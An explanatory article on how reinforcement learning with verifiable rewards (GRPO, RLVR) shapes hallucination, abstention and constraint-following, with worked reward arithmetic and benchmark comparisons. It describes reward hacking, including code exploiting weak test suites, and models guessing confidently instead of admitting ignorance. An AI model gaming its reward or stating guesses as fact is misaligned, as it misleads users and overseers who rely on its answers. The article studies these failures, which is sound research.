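# How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards affects hallucination and constraint-following in language models

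## What does training with verifiable rewards check, and what does it leave unchecked?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks that a program can grade, mostly mathematics and code. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities set by training. During RLVR, the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program called the checker marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the answers that scored above average more probable. Developers use RLVR to build reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

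In a mathematics task, the checker usually just compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Users also want the model's statements to be true and want it to do what they asked, in the form they asked for. The evidence is mixed on whether training on gradable problems makes models better or worse at these two things, and interpreting it requires knowing in some detail what the reward measures.

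### One training step

Suppose the prompt is a competition problem with a known numerical answer. The model attempts it many times, and its responses differ because each token is chosen partly at random. Each response contains some reasoning and then a final answer in an agreed place, often a box. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest form of the grading rule, in which a program extracts the boxed answer and awards 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer and not on the reasoning before it.

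The rewards then become advantages. An answer's advantage is how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes it for answer *i* as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's own reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group.

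If two of eight answers in a group are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for each correct answer and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for each wrong one. Dividing these by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.433, gives +1.73 and −0.58. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of the correct answers and lower that of the wrong ones, in proportion to those numbers. Two mechanisms keep the change small. One caps how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and the other penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Training then continues with the next batch of problems.

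Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, which Li and Ng (2025) criticise in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. If one of the two correct answers contains a false statement halfway through, the update raises the probability of that statement along with the rest of the answer.

If all eight answers are wrong, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) Eight correct answers give the same result, since 1 − 1 is also 0. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time produces eight failures in about two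 thirds of its groups (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and keeps sampling until every group in the batch has both correct and incorrect answers.

The training signal comes from comparing the model's own attempts at the same problem. Training makes a wrong answer less likely only if the model also produced a better one in the same set of attempts, so it does not correct an error that the model makes every time.

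The division by the standard deviation is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) says it introduces bias and proposes dropping it. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on Big-Math, very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. The dispute probably matters little for truthfulness and constraint-following, because the division affects how much each problem counts, not which answers earn the reward.

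### Where the method came from

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), mainly to save computation. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network about as large as the model to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO uses the group average instead. The rewards in that work came from a trained scoring model, not from a rule as in the work that followed.

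*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name RLVR. It used a rule to assign rewards and PPO to train the model. A verifiably correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned 0. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts came from two mathematics datasets, which contributed 7,473 and 7,500. The other 14,973 were instructions with explicit requirements, used to train constraint-following.

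DeepSeek combined GRPO with rule-based rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and most later systems did the same. Its model R1-Zero learned from two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Over 10,400 training steps, with 16 answers sampled per question, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

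Before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), reinforcement learning for chatbots mostly meant training on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and its score serves as the reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes the two methods by their judge, which is a learned model in preference tuning and a program in RLVR. A learned judge can score anything, including politeness and suitable caution, but its score is only an approximation. Long training tends to result in reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For that reason, DeepSeek kept learned judges out of R1's reasoning training. It added preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

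Programs that check answers can also miss faults. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes code that exploits a weak set of tests. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far in claiming that RLVR effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler, and it later warns of solutions that pass verification but fail to generalize. The *Guide* also lists factual questions among the domains where checkers exist, since answers can be looked up in a database. Checkers can therefore test factual accuracy in principle, and a question with a short known answer, such as a date, is as easy to use in RLVR as an equation. Even so, developers have mostly trained on mathematics, logic and code.

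### Three routes to a reasoning model

Some reasoning models were not trained with RLVR, which matters for almost every comparison in the literature. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups the models by how their developers made them.

Flagship models usually get a cold start, which is supervised training to reproduce long worked solutions, followed by RLVR. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B were trained this way. R1-Zero and DAPO-Qwen-32B were trained without a cold start, using reinforcement learning on a base model, one that has learned only to continue text. The third route is distillation, supervised training on the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek made a family of small models this way by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. A distilled model may well pick up its teacher's habits, but it was not itself trained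 on a reward, so its failures are weak evidence about what RLVR does.

Even a model from the full route combines several kinds of training. R1 began with thousands of cold-start examples, followed by a round of rule-based reinforcement learning. It then went through supervised training on some 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed rule-based and preference rewards. In the scores DeepSeek published for each stage, the rule-based round raised R1's result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality, from 50.1 to 55.8, while the final mixed round raised it from 62.1 to 87.6. Comparing only the finished R1 with an ordinary chatbot would not separate the effects of these stages. To isolate the effect of RLVR, an experimenter has to test the same model before and after RLVR training, with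 everything else held fixed.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It takes three forms that studies measure in different ways.

The simplest error is a wrong fact. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town, which has never hosted them.

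A model can also answer a question that has no answer. In another of their examples, the model is asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and describes its unique collections of novels. The same happens in mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) had a model rewrite competition problems so that essential information was missing. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, the rest average 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number. The rewritten version doesn't say that the integers start with 1. A model trained by ordinary RLVR assumed without basis that there were 18 integers and answered 37. That answer works if the integers start at 27, but 69 integers starting at 1 also fit, and then the erased number is 7. The model should have abstained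 by answering "I don't know".

The third form is a claim that a supplied source does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two examples, both summaries of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. One summary contradicts the article by stating that the agency rejected the vaccine. The other adds a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine trial, which the article does not support.

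Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. Bang and colleagues distinguish it from factual error and define it as inconsistency with the training data or the supplied text. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it says Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Games, even though that answer was wrong by late 2024. A model does hallucinate if it is asked where a document says the 2024 Games took place and answers Paris when the document says Mars, even though Paris was the real host. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues prefer one broad category, an inaccurate picture of some reference world, provided that each evaluation specifies that world. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts only confident incorrect answers, and its audit found that 35% of recent papers on hallucination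 define the term that way.

A "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows how the study counted answers such as "I don't know." If a model starts giving that answer to half of the questions it used to get wrong, it makes half as many confident errors, but its accuracy stays the same.

The definition of hallucination should include confidence because readers rely on it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible but incorrect guesses that a model gives instead of expressing uncertainty. The wording seldom shows that an answer is a guess. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models also answered 471 times when the question left out necessary context, and only 27 of those answers named the missing context or stated what was assumed. A good match between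 a model's confidence and how often it is right is called calibration.

### Constraints and open-ended tasks

A constraint is an explicit requirement on the response, such as a word limit, a format or a forbidden action. Some constraints are code-checkable, meaning that a few lines of code can test them by counting words, confirming that the output is valid JSON (a standard data format) or searching for a banned word. *Tulu 3* used only code-checkable constraints in its constraint prompts. It added constraints from the benchmark IFEval to randomly chosen ordinary instructions, and used a small verification function for each constraint template. Other constraints need a judge, because no short program can decide whether a reply is tactful, whether a ten-year-old could follow an explanation, or whether a summary kept to the main points.

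Code can check whether a response meets a constraint, such as a 200-word limit, without checking whether the response makes sense, so nonsense within the limit would pass. The constraint may also differ from the ones users set. For R1-Zero's format reward, DeepSeek chose a single constraint and applied it to every problem. A model can learn to put its reasoning between tags perfectly without getting better at following the requirements that users come up with. Some rewards are built for varied constraints, but they have their own problems.

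Open-ended tasks, such as writing a condolence letter or advising on a career, have many acceptable answers, no single reference answer to compare with, and no test that separates good answers from bad. Variety alone does not make a task uncheckable, since thousands of different programs can sort a list correctly and a test suite will accept them all. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, so it used supervised data from human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Many real requests combine requirements that a program can check with others that it can't. If a product description must be at most 80 words, mention the warranty and sound friendly, a program can check the length and partly check the warranty information, but only a reader can assess the tone.

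### What the reward depends on

Properties that earn no reward still change during training, because the update changes the probability of whole answers and everything in them. Length is a well-documented example. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using GRPO with a correctness-only reward, and another on worked solutions. The GRPO version wrote 43.9% more tokens on average, 745 against 518. Part of such growth may come from a quirk in GRPO's formula, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues. The comparison is also between two training methods rather than before and after training, but it does show that a property can differ considerably under a reward that never measures it.

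The same applies to truthfulness and obedience to constraints. The table shows a typical mathematics reward with no extra terms. Its last row gives the model an incentive to guess.

| Property of the response | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Final answer | Decides it: 1 for a match with the reference, 0 otherwise |
| Facts and steps in the reasoning | None |
| Expressed confidence | None: a lucky guess earns as much as a proof |
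| A length limit in the request | None |
| Tone | None |
| Admission of ignorance | Earns 0, the same as a wrong answer |

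## Do reasoning models hallucinate more than the models they were built from?

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that made up facts about people more often than its older reasoning model o1. OpenAI (2025) published the results in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. They come from PersonQA, a set of questions about people whose answers are public knowledge. For each model OpenAI gave an accuracy and a hallucination rate, which fill the first two columns here:

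| Model | Correct | False | No answer | False, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The other two columns are calculated from OpenAI's two rates, on the assumption that both are shares of all the questions. This seems right because o1's correct and false answers add up to only 63%. They would add up to 100% if OpenAI had left out the unanswered questions.

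So o3 got more questions right than o1 and also more wrong, because it answered far more of them. The share of questions answered rose by 29 percentage points, 12 from correct answers and 17 from false ones. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall. The share of answers that were false also rose, from 25% to 36%, but this doesn't mean that o3 has less factual knowledge. Presumably, o1 skipped the questions it was least likely to get right, and any model that answers those will get many of them wrong.

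On SimpleQA, a broader set of short factual questions, the gap was smaller. o3 answered 49% of the questions correctly and 51% incorrectly, leaving none unanswered, while o1 answered 47% correctly and 44% incorrectly. The small model, o4-mini, answered 20% correctly and 79% incorrectly. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models store less knowledge, but had no firm explanation for the difference between o1 and o3 and called for more research.

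These figures compare two generations of reasoning models, not a reasoning model with the model it was built from. OpenAI trains the whole o-series, including o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning. The extra false answers could come from more of that training or from anything else OpenAI changed between the generations.

### Accuracy by training route

DeepSeek had meanwhile reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA after its reasoning training, which seemed to contradict OpenAI's experience. To find out why, Yao and colleagues compared a dozen reasoning models with earlier or non-reasoning versions of the same models. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, which its makers picked to be hard for GPT-4, and 17,944 easier ones from TriviaQA. They removed the Wikipedia excerpt that TriviaQA normally supplies with each question, so the models had to answer from memory. They used another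 model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each answer was correct.

The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the comparison model and then for the reasoning model.

| Reasoning model | Compared with | Route | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3, chat version | Cold start, then RL | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Same model, thinking off | Cold start, then RL | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
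| GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B, chat version | Cold start, then RL | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Its base model | Cold start, then RL | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Its base model | RL only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Its base model | RL only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Its base model | RL only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |

All four models that had a cold start before reinforcement learning beat their comparison model on both tests. Among models that had reinforcement learning without a cold start, five of six scores fell. All five distilled models lost accuracy on average across the two tests, from 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B to 9.6 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although three of their ten scores rose slightly.

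Yao and colleagues conclude that the full route tends to reduce hallucination and that either half of it alone tends to increase it. However, the four favourable pairs are weak evidence about training. Qwen3-32B is a single model with its thinking switched on or off, so its gain shows only that thinking before answering helps. DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, but Yao and colleagues compared it with the chat version because the base version was too expensive to run. They made a similar substitution for the smaller GLM model because its developers never released the base version. Only the larger GLM model was compared with its own base. Its gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA could be luck, because a score near 9% on 4,326 questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Its gain of 2.7 points on TriviaQA is too large to be luck.

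The RL-only pairs are better evidence because each compares the exact starting model with the same model after reinforcement learning. The pairs come from three teams with different data, so they are not one controlled experiment, but they suggest that RLVR increases hallucination.

It seems unlikely that training on mathematics erased two thirds of what MiMo knew about the world. Yao and colleagues suspect that the training was unstable, since models of this kind often got stuck repeating themselves or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. When a model fails to give an answer, its accuracy falls even though it hasn't hallucinated. Accuracy can also rise along with hallucination, as in both of OpenAI's tests, where o3 was more accurate than o1 but hallucinated more.

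### Why two studies disagree about R1

Li and Ng reached the opposite conclusion. They compared six pairs of reasoning and ordinary models, and the reasoning models hallucinated far more on three benchmarks. One pair was DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for which Yao and colleagues found an improvement. Since both studies compared these two models, the disagreement must come from differences in the tests.

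Two of the three benchmarks, TruthfulQA and its Chinese counterpart HalluQA, contain questions that invite popular misconceptions. A second model judges whether each answer is truthful, and the hallucination rate is the share of untruthful answers. These benchmarks test a different kind of knowledge from SimpleQA. A long chain of thought might help a model recall an obscure date but not stop it from repeating a folk belief. The scoring also differs, because an answer that commits to nothing contains no falsehood. Caution can therefore lower a model's hallucination rate on these tests, but it earns no credit on an accuracy test.

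For the third benchmark, HaluEval, Li and Ng gave the model a question with two candidate answers and asked it which was factually correct. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong choices, which is 100% minus accuracy, so knowing more but guessing more can't explain R1's higher rate. R1 was worse than V3 at judging the answers it was given. That is a weakness, but it is only loosely a matter of hallucination, because the model makes no factual claim beyond its choice.

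Li and Ng then read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. This is useful for understanding how R1 fails, but because they picked only cases where R1 had done worse, they couldn't measure how often the extra reasoning corrected an answer that V3 got wrong.

Li and Ng also blame reinforcement learning and offer a theoretical account of its effect. The choice of models matters a great deal here because four of the six reasoning models are distilled versions of R1, with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Li and Ng included them on the grounds that they think in a similar way to models that did. For the other two, R1 and QwQ-32B, the comparison is again with a chat model, not with the model each was built from.

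The comparison with chat models may also have made the distilled models look worse. Li and Ng compared the distilled Llama model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had tuned for conversation, but Yao and colleagues list Llama 3.1 8B without that tuning as the model DeepSeek started from. If conversational tuning teaches a model some caution, the distilled model may have lacked that caution from the start.

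The two studies do agree about distillation. Both tested the distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and the distilled Llama model with 8 billion, and found them less reliable than the ordinary models they were compared with.

### More answers, including more wrong ones

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does much to settle the dispute over R1 by reporting how often each model gave no answer. On a factual question set, V3 gave no usable answer to 480 questions, compared with 81 for R1. On the questions that both attempted, R1 was right 34.6% of the time and V3 27.5%.

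R1 was therefore more accurate on the questions V3 was willing to answer, but it also answered about 400 more, on which Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy as modest. Whether it gave more false answers in total depends on the size of these two effects. Suppose both models attempted the same 3,500 questions. R1's advantage of 7.1 points would then mean about 250 fewer false answers on those questions. If it got a quarter of the 400 additional questions right, it would add 300 false answers. On those assumptions, R1 would be more accurate on the shared questions but would give about 50 more false answers than V3 overall.

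R1 was also better calibrated than V3. Tu and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The error was 0.496 for V3 and 0.317 for R1. R1's calibration was still poor, since its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average.

The smaller models in the same study had no such gains to show:

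| Model | No usable answer | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat version | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, distilled from R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, trained with RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat version | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, trained with RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |

Here the models nearly stopped abstaining but knew no more than before. Tu and colleagues call this attempt inflation and attribute it to RLVR, writing that stronger RLVR-trained models attempt far more questions. Their figures only partly support this, because the distilled models stopped abstaining just as completely as the ones trained with reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that these side effects also appear after supervised training heavy on reasoning.

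That doesn't fully rule out reinforcement learning as a cause, since the distilled models could have learned the behavior from R1. Counting abstentions in finished models therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. It is also unclear exactly what the first column measures, because Tu and colleagues counted an item as unattempted if they could extract no answer from the response. They acknowledge that a different extraction rule would change the totals. Some of the 2,492 blanks from the 32B chat model may have been formatting failures rather than abstentions.

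The paper also criticizes how developers measure the benefits of RLVR, which matters to anyone deciding whether those benefits justify more false answers. Developers often let the new model make more attempts per problem than the old one, or report the best of several settings. When Tu and colleagues tested published models under uniform conditions, averaging 32 attempts per problem, some scores fell considerably. Open-RS3, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, dropped from a reported 46.7% on the 2024 AIME to 30.9%. Other scores barely changed, and a few rose.

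Some models had also evidently been trained on test problems. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular mathematics benchmark, and the model still reached the correct answer 58% of the time. It never did so when given truncated problems from the newer 2025 AIME. A similar check on SimpleQA found no special advantage for Qwen models, so leaked test problems are probably a smaller worry for the factual comparisons than for the mathematical ones.

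Tu and colleagues want every accuracy figure reported with the share of questions left unanswered, the accuracy on questions that both models attempted, and a measure of calibration. When a model judges the answers, they also want the same answers scored under several prompts. Yao and colleagues' accuracy tables meet none of these requirements, and their only judge, Qwen3-32B, was also one of the models tested.

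### What "hallucination rate" means in the 2026 rankings

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the most current figures. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the benchmark used to produce them. The benchmark has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers. The questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software, and were selected to be hard for leading models. The models get no search tool, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

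A grading model then sorts each response into one of four classes. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

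The rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. Correct answers don't appear in the denominator, so the rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are false. A rate of 50% means that when the model didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time.

The choice of denominator for the hallucination rate can change which model looks worse. OpenAI reported PersonQA hallucination rates of 48% for o4-mini and 33% for o3. The formula used by Jackson and colleagues would give 75% for o4-mini, 80% for o3 and 30% for o1 on the same test results. o3 knew more of the answers than o4-mini, but when it didn't know an answer, it was slightly more likely to make one up.

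In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis) keeps the original formula, but rates from the two versions are not comparable because the questions differ. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% on the old questions (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and 4% on the new ones (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went only from 51% to 50%.

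The repairs to faulty questions might account for some of Argon's drop. If a model rarely gives a wrong answer, a good part of its apparent errors could come from wrong official answers. Removing easy questions can't directly account for the drop, because a question that a model answers correctly never counts towards its rate.

These are some results for version 1.1. The setting in brackets is how much reasoning the model was allowed. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage false, and some of the entries were calculated from it.

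| Model | Correct | False, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

OpenAI's newest models are at the upper end of this range. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

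Fable 5.2 has the highest net score and a hallucination rate about fourteen times Argon's. It answers about four fifths of the questions correctly, but on more than half of the rest it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the old questions, Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost identical net scores, 42 and 43. Argon was right on 50% and wrong on 7 or 8%, while Astra was right on 63% and wrong on 19%. Someone playing a quiz would prefer Astra, but a lawyer checking a citation might well prefer Argon because it gives fewer wrong answers.

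All of these are reasoning models, and their developers almost certainly trained them with reinforcement learning on gradable tasks, although none has published its full training details. A shared training method can't explain why one model has a rate of 4% and another 59%. RLVR may still push every model towards guessing, and some developers may counteract this better than others, but the method doesn't make a high rate unavoidable. The rate also doesn't seem to rise steadily as models get better at reasoning. On the benchmark's original questions, GPT-5 at its high setting had a rate of 81% in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had 51% a year later. Accuracy rose from 39% to 63% between the two models, so the share of all questions answered falsely fell from about 49% to 19%.

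Model size doesn't reliably predict hallucination either. OpenAI's remark that smaller models tend to hallucinate more holds, at least for o4-mini, when false answers are counted as a share of all questions. Yet LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 8%. It can presumably answer very few of the benchmark's questions correctly, but it usually abstains from the rest.

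Some of the spread may reflect instruction-following more than knowledge or honesty. The prompt tells the model to abstain unless it is confident, so a model that ignores instructions will get a high rate even if it could have judged its own uncertainty well. A low rate comes partly from following that instruction, and the same model might guess more often for a user who hasn't asked for caution.

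Comparisons with models that do little or no reasoning are inconclusive. In the 2025 results, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with no reasoning training, had a better net score than newer reasoning models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast. But GPT-5 also guessed heavily when Jackson and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. The cleanest comparison is between two settings of the same model, because training can't explain the difference. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% with medium reasoning effort and 11% with high effort. At high effort, it more often reasoned its way to a wrong answer where it would otherwise have abstained or given a partial one.

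## Why does a right-or-wrong reward teach a model to guess?

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing has the higher average reward whenever the model has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday.

This shows which behavior earns the most reward, but a training algorithm works from samples rather than calculated expected values. For example, a GRPO group of eight responses to a hard question might contain four guesses, one of them correct, and four abstentions. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the correct guess has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven responses −0.38. The update makes the three wrong guesses and the four abstentions less likely. But the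 four guesses have a total advantage of about +1.5 and the four abstentions about −1.5, so the model shifts towards guessing.

If none of the guesses is right, all eight rewards are 0 and the model doesn't change, even though the abstentions were the better responses. An abstention earns the lowest possible reward, so it can never score above its group's average, and no update will favor it.

Much of the pressure against abstaining comes from questions that the model can answer. If seven responses are correct and one is "I don't know", the abstention has an advantage of −2.65. This penalty is appropriate because the model can answer the question. An ordinary RLVR training set contains only problems with answers, so abstaining is never the best response. Learning to avoid abstaining becomes a problem when users ask questions that have no answer, or none that the model knows.

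### Benchmarks that grade the same way

Kalai and colleagues made the expected-value argument about benchmarks, not about RLVR. They proved that if a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score each response from 1 to 10, but saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

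Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms, so they can end up selecting models that guess even if no training reward ever penalized abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example. On SimpleQA, o4-mini ranks slightly above the newer GPT-5-mini in accuracy, even though o4-mini is wrong more than three quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

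The other half of the theory concerns pretraining, when a model learns to continue text before any reward is involved. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would make a good classifier, but no classifier can tell true birthdays from false ones without having seen them. Later training therefore starts from a model that is already prone to false answers, and the reward affects whether it states them.

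Some critics accept the incentive argument but doubt how much it explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, which guessing incentives then amplify. Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate for pretrained models, but they don't regard hallucination as unavoidable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no real notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This is a fair criticism of the pretraining theory's origins, but it doesn't affect the argument about guessing, which assumes only that a grader scores the answers.

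The *Nature* paper's own experiment raises a more serious difficulty for this explanation. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule with each question. They offered partial credit for abstaining, at levels equivalent to deducting 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. If guessing were only a sensible response to the grading rule, a new rule should have stopped it. The experiment doesn't show whether the models overestimated their chances or kept a habit acquired under a different rule.

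The same experiment does support the claim about developers' incentives. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced both errors and accuracy when no rule was stated, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. Once the rule was stated, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

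### The hallucination tax

In May 2025 Shi and colleagues had already tested what RLVR does to abstention. They named the loss of abstention the hallucination tax.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini 40,307 competition problems to make unanswerable. It could delete a key condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. For example, it changed a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 into one about subsets of "some positive integers". o3-mini chose the change that best suited each problem and could leave a problem alone if none did.

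Shi and colleagues then used PPO to train two base models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The prompt told the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. On an unanswerable problem, it earned 1 and any other answer earned 0.

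Shi and colleagues trained one copy of each model only on ordinary problems and another with 10% of those problems replaced by unanswerable ones. They tested both copies on 600 unanswerable word problems from a set called UMWP, 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 of their own altered problems, which people had verified. The refusal rate is the share of questions for which the model's boxed answer was "I don't know". In each cell of the table, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training that included unanswerable problems. The last column gives accuracy on AMC23, a set of answerable competition problems.

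| Model | UMWP, refused | SelfAware, refused | Altered problems, refused | AMC23, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

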